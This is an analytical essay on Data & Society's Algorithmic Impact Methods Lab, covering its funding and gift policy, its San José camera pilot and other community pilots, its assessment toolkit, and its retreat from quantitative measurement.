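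The Siegel support was probably connected to Singh. The foundation's research fellows come from institutions it already funds, and those institutions choose them. Siegel Family Endowment's *Meet Our 2022-2023 Siegel Research Fellows* lists Singh with a project on qualitative methods for AIAs. He was a fellow again in 2023–2024, when the foundation's *Ranjit Singh* listed him as a senior researcher at AIMLab. If this was the support Data & Society meant, the foundation was funding research on the lab's central question before the lab opened.

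Siegel Family Endowment's *2023 Giving To Date* (2023) includes $300,000 for Data & Society but gives no purpose, so the sum cannot be treated as AIMLab's budget. Data & Society's own list of donors shows support from both funders for 2022–2024, with further grants starting in 2024, but gives no amounts or purposes.

Data & Society's 2023 annual report lists fifteen supporters, including the Ford, MacArthur and Knight foundations, and some of their money may have reached the lab through the general budget. Luminate, which had helped pay for the 2021 research, is also on the list, but Data & Society did not name it as a funder of AIMLab.

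### The gift policy

Because AIMLab warned against industry control of assessment, it had reason to be careful about its own funding. Five weeks before the launch, Data & Society published its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). Under a policy in force since January 2020, the institute's staff review each potential donor's ethics, the other groups the donor supports, its commitment to diversity and any conditions on the gift. They turn down donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with the institute's values or whose apparent influence could cast doubt on its independence. The institute publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, along with its tax filings and audited accounts.

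Data & Society's disclosures show that neither of AIMLab's named launch funders is a technology company, and that Microsoft, whose gift helped found the institute in 2013, made its last grant in 2017. The gift policy came more than two years later, so it did not end that relationship. The policy also does not rule out every link with industry, as the 2024 donors include the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, a partnership between a university and IBM.

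The institute refuses gifts from donors whose identity it doesn't know, but it lets donors stay anonymous to the public, and its donor list for 2022 has one entry marked "Anonymous". The institute applies this policy itself, and its statement names no outside body that could overrule a decision. By the definition in its own 2021 research, the institute is therefore open but not fully accountable.

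No gift policy can guarantee that funders have no influence on research, because a foundation can affect what gets studied simply by choosing which proposals to support. Data & Society acknowledges that depending on donations puts both its independence and its ability to carry out its work at risk. AIMLab's ability to carry out its work was a practical concern because its method required "prolonged engagement with communities", while the grants from its two launch funders were listed for periods of about one to two years.

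## How the first pilots changed the mission

After the launch, AIMLab's researchers worked with a city government, nonprofits and companies, and Data & Society lists seven kinds of pilot:

- asking community members to "red-team" a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence, which means deliberately trying to make it fail;
- bringing community organisations into the assessment of a city's object detection system;
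- analysing chatbots meant for wellness and care;
- studying "green AI" in terms of human rights, carbon and water;
- helping communities assess the effects of data centres;
- helping workers collect data on algorithmic wage discrimination and on what generative AI does to their jobs;
- joining a red-teaming exercise on election misinformation.

The first three pilots took place in San José, South Africa and San Francisco. The South African pilot, with the organisations Kwanele and Mozilla, concerned the chatbot for survivors, and participants warned that it could retraumatise its intended users. In San Francisco, the lab worked with a wellness company, and participants worried that users would come to depend on its chatbot. Data & Society concluded that people did not need technical expertise to challenge a system's premise.

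San José is the best case to examine closely, because the city, a federal agency and several journalists also wrote about it.

### What San José was testing

In July 2023 the San José city council told its staff to find out whether object detection, software that picks out particular things in images, could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, trace the pilot to that instruction. From December a city-owned Toyota fitted with cameras drove through Council District 10, and four companies ran their software on the footage. One of them, Xloop Digital, looked for signs that someone was living in a vehicle, such as litter on the road, a line of parked RVs or a coffee maker on the dashboard, according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?*

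*Detecting Road Issues and Debris in San José*, a City of San José planning document, lists six targets: dumped rubbish, graffiti, potholes, parking violations, and two that serve as people's homes, tent encampments and lived-in vehicles.

Officials gave different reasons for wanting to find lived-in vehicles. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer, told reporters that it would help the city decide where to send homeless outreach teams. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where the vehicles were "so that we can manage them". At Mahan's urging, the council had recently agreed to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools, so a map of lived-in vehicles would be as useful for towing as for outreach.

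The planning document shows how the city thought about risk before it heard from residents. The template included a reminder to consider involving people affected by the system, and staff named the transport, information technology and legal departments. They considered what would happen if the software missed a pothole or someone stole the footage, and they noticed that the software might mark older cars in poorer neighbourhoods as abandoned. But they did not discuss what could happen to a person whose home the software identified correctly, the kind of harm that an accuracy test would miss, according to the 2021 research.

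The City of San José's data rules for the pilot, published on its *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* page, banned staff from using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status. Police could not actively monitor the footage, but they could ask for stored recordings.

### How the sessions ran

Staff in the city's digital privacy office were already working with AIMLab on an assessment when the pilot became controversial. The lab heard mostly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, while the city directly contacted organisations representing homeless people. Young and Kneese do not name the organisations or give the number of participants. Some people who spoke to the lab about lived-in vehicles may never have lived in one.

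Stand-ins of this kind are common. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which included interviews with 12 people who had written papers on participatory projects, found that teams often relied on proxies when they lacked the time or money to involve people as fully as they wanted. AIMLab's researchers knew that using proxies for whole communities could increase distrust, and Data & Society (2024) warned of this in January 2024.

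The lab's published session plan, *Session 2 Run of Show*, uses an object detection pilot as its example, so it probably resembles what happened in San José. In the plan, city staff get five to seven minutes of a 90-minute meeting to explain the problem, the technology and where they will use it. The facilitator then spends ten minutes on first reactions and fifteen minutes each on hopes, concerns and expectations. The questions about expectations cover who can see the data, how long the city keeps it, and what protections community members should have. Afterwards, the researchers identify the main questions, worries and personal experiences, and take their analysis back to the groups for comment.

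Many residents in San José feared that the city would use the system to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. They also went well beyond the technology the city had asked them about, talking about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and poor support for people with mental health problems, and asking whether the city was doing enough to prevent displacement.

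### The Guardian's report and the city's response

While the assessment was under way in 2024, *The Guardian* published a front-page article by Todd Feathers, who called the pilot the country's first attempt at automated surveillance of homelessness. The reaction was fierce, and one campaign group called the pilot dystopian.

Young and Kneese acknowledge that the article raised many of the same concerns as residents had, but was more effective at getting the city to respond. Staff said they would reassess the pilot, and the city moved its focus from "vehicle blight", lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. If this account is right, most of the pressure on the city came from the article, while the assessment helped to provide an alternative focus.

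The city would have had practical reasons to change course even if nobody had complained. It was still considering looking for tents when *Governing* reported on the pilot, after *The Guardian* had done so. *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (US Department of Transportation, 2025) summarises the status report in which the city attributed the removal of encampment and graffiti detection to limited capacity as well as privacy concerns. The technology had also performed badly on some of the most controversial tasks. It was 97% accurate on potholes but only 12.5% accurate on lived-in vehicles, although it reached 70% on RVs. It could not reliably enforce the 72-hour limit because it lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly.

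It is also unclear how complete the change was. In a September 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, city officials still described the cameras' AI as trained to spot lived-in vehicles. They may have been describing the original pilot, since StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* says the second phase covered hazards such as potholes, mattresses and vegetation, and doesn't mention lived-in vehicles. Removing tents from the list of targets also does not fully protect the people in them. The federal summary notes concerns that the software could mistake encampments for trash.

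The change of purpose also affected whom the city consulted. In February 2025 it held two webinars on the second phase for people directly affected, such as members of bicycle clubs, according to Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit that supported the project. Cyclists were an obvious group to ask about bike lanes, but the people with most to fear from the first phase were no longer the main audience. In early survey responses, residents accepted the use of AI as long as humans oversaw it. But a caption in the same article describes a future system with "no need for a human being in the process" to check what the AI detects.

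Young and Kneese concluded from the case that assessors should report directly to senior decision-makers, hold some sessions in public, treat a slower timetable as a benefit in itself and find allies, such as journalists, who can draw attention to the findings. City staff told them that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. As Young and Kneese acknowledge, the advice about journalists is the hardest to follow, because a city may not let an assessor see the system if it expects the assessor to brief reporters.

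### From impact assessment to impact engagement

By September 2024 the team had stopped thinking of its work mainly as "impact assessment" and begun to call it "impact engagement". *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), Data & Society's essay on lessons from the field, gives the long work of building relationships as the reason. The researchers had to earn the trust of the staff who ran each system and of the people it might affect, and almost every pilot took far longer than they had expected.

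The essay reports that one product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop, and the team had to rearrange the session in a hurry. Some of the staff they worked with lost their jobs, and others were rushing because their contracts were about to end. Their knowledge of the project could be lost when they left. The researchers began using a template to discuss power, decision-making and shared values with possible partners before deciding whether a project was too risky.

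Participants also changed the work. In one project, city residents wanted workshops where they could learn about AI, instead of only evaluating a system for the city. This is a small example of participatory action research, because the residents set part of the agenda. San José was a more limited example. Residents there widened the discussion to housing and helped identify a different priority, but the city had chosen the technology and kept control of the final decision.

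The lack of a final say was a problem across the pilots. The researchers wrote that they often had no direct influence over what an organisation did with their findings, and that one or two workshops should not be "the end of the story" even when the organisation's technical staff accepted every recommendation. "Engagement" is a more accurate name for work like this, but it sets a lower standard, because a team can engage people successfully without establishing what a system does to them or changing it.

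The researchers also worried that their involvement could make a harmful system look respectable. In January 2024, they had brought up the environmental study of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which the government used to justify construction even though the study did not fully examine the consequences for Inuit life. AIMLab refused to certify systems as safe, but a company or city could still point out that it had consulted people.

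They answered that outsiders can sometimes make it safer for staff inside an organisation to object. Some partners had said that the lab's presence allowed them to refuse a project, slow it down or argue for abolishing it. This is plausible, since an employee who objects alone takes a greater risk than one who can cite an outside researcher. But the essay does not identify a system that anyone stopped for this reason. Data & Society later acknowledged that without outside pressure or a commitment to act, assessments risk "sliding into symbolism".

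### The toolkit

Data & Society turned what it had learned from eighteen months of pilots into a free toolkit for people who want to run such a process themselves. Its main users are city employees, but the lab also wrote it for nonprofits and product teams in companies. The procedure has four main steps:

1. **Choose whom to ask.** Staff pick at least three groups, looking for people whom similar software has treated badly or who have had little say in the organisation's decisions about technology.
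2. **Find organisations that represent them.** The best partners are unions, membership groups or service providers with full-time staff and an interest in policy, according to Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*.
3. **Hold two 90-minute sessions with each organisation.** One introduces AI in general, and the other covers the system that staff are considering.
4. **Analyse and report.** Staff identify the main concerns and complete a report, which the lab recommends that they publish and share with participants.

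In Data & Society's *Start Here*, the guide that opens the toolkit, the lab tells organisers to provide gift cards for participants, a fee for the partner organisation, trained interpreters, food and childcare options. Someone must also answer questions from the public afterwards, though an online form is enough if staff monitor it. Paying people addresses one of the 2021 report's criticisms of consultation.

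The resource list covers two sessions per organisation, but the session plan includes another, at which participants comment on the analysis. An organiser who budgets from the list could therefore leave out the session where participants can correct what staff have written about them.

An organisation can use the toolkit at six points: when it defines the problem, when it asks vendors for information, during a pilot, when it evaluates the pilot, at deployment and in a crisis. The lab advises starting as early as possible. *Gear Shift* (Young, Fox and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about public agencies and considers the period before procurement the most important. The assessment may have led San José to change direction, but four vendors were already testing their software by then.

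The latest edition, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), came out in May. The institute produced it with the GovAI Coalition, in which San José has a leading role, and this should help it reach other cities. But the organisation that wants the system still chooses the groups, runs the sessions and writes the report. Data & Society criticises conventional assessments for relying on "self-reported checklists". Its own process gets much more information from affected people, but the results are still self-reported unless someone outside the organisation checks them.

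### What happened to measurement

At its launch, AIMLab promised to show that people could measure the effects of algorithmic systems. But the toolkit's process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system", and the 2026 edition repeats this statement. Organisers instead use the process to find gaps, answer questions and identify risks before a project goes ahead.

The lab made this choice for two reasons. Many organisations lack a large technical team but can hold a meeting. Numerical evaluations also tend to rely on data from systems already in use, which may already have harmed people. In the outreach plan, the lab gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need and so underestimated how sick Black patients were. The lab suggests that patients' groups would probably have asked the right questions if the company had explained the algorithm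 to them first.

A patient who knew that some people go without care might have objected, with good reason, to spending as a measure of need, but somebody would have had to explain that design choice clearly. The evidence of how badly it affected Black patients came from researchers who analysed data. Organisations can also run some tests before full deployment, as San José did with its cameras. Conversations help people decide what to test, but they cannot show how often a problem occurs or how many people it affects.

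The change seems to have been partly a deliberate choice of method. In 2021 the researchers had already argued that measurement alone could not establish whether an assessment had covered enough of the harm. The lab's session plan also describes participants' concerns as "high-priority items for measurement", so the conversations could be the first stage of a longer process.

The lab's toolkit helps a city record residents' fears but does not include the next stage, testing whether those fears are justified. In that respect, the lab has retreated from its launch promise. Residents of San José feared that detection would lead to punishment more often than help. The city could test this by counting how many detections led to a tow, a fine or an offer of shelter, and comparing the results with what happened to similar vehicles that the cameras had not recorded. Its published accuracy figures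 do not measure these outcomes.

### Participation and scale

Even without measurement, the process takes a lot of work. Three groups with one partner organisation each would need six sessions, or nine hours of meetings, for a single system. Staff would also have to find the organisations, arrange interpreters and analyse the discussions. If the software changed, they would have to repeat some of this work.

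This might be manageable for a city testing one set of cameras. It is much harder for a company whose chatbot has users in many countries, because a concern that matters in one place may not arise in another. In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) examine this conflict between participatory methods, which depend on local relationships, and commercial AI, which companies build centrally and distribute widely. They think participation can grow if people invest in the organisations and infrastructure it needs, much as companies have invested in expanding AI.

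Young has also argued that it is possible to resolve the tension, because affected people can direct developers towards problems worth solving. The toolkit could save each city from inventing its own process. It cannot easily replace an outside researcher who may tell staff things they do not want to hear, or reproduce the trust that AIMLab took months to build. Cities could share interpreters, training and published findings, but each would still need its own relationships with residents.

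### The claim of federal influence

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget issued the draft guidance that Data & Society later linked to its own work. The draft would have required agencies to complete an impact assessment for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. For AI that affected rights, agencies would also have had to consult affected groups.

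These requirements fit the recommendations in *Assembling Accountability*, but they also resemble earlier proposals from the AI Now Institute and existing practice in Canada, so the similarity does not show where the drafters got the idea. Another reason to doubt that AIMLab contributed is that two months later, Data & Society wrote that it was "not yet clear" how algorithmic impact assessments would work in practice.

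The office finalised the guidance in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it with memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum kept the impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for agency decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must also test these systems before deployment, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. They must seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, but the memorandum does not prescribe AIMLab's method or a similar one. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system.
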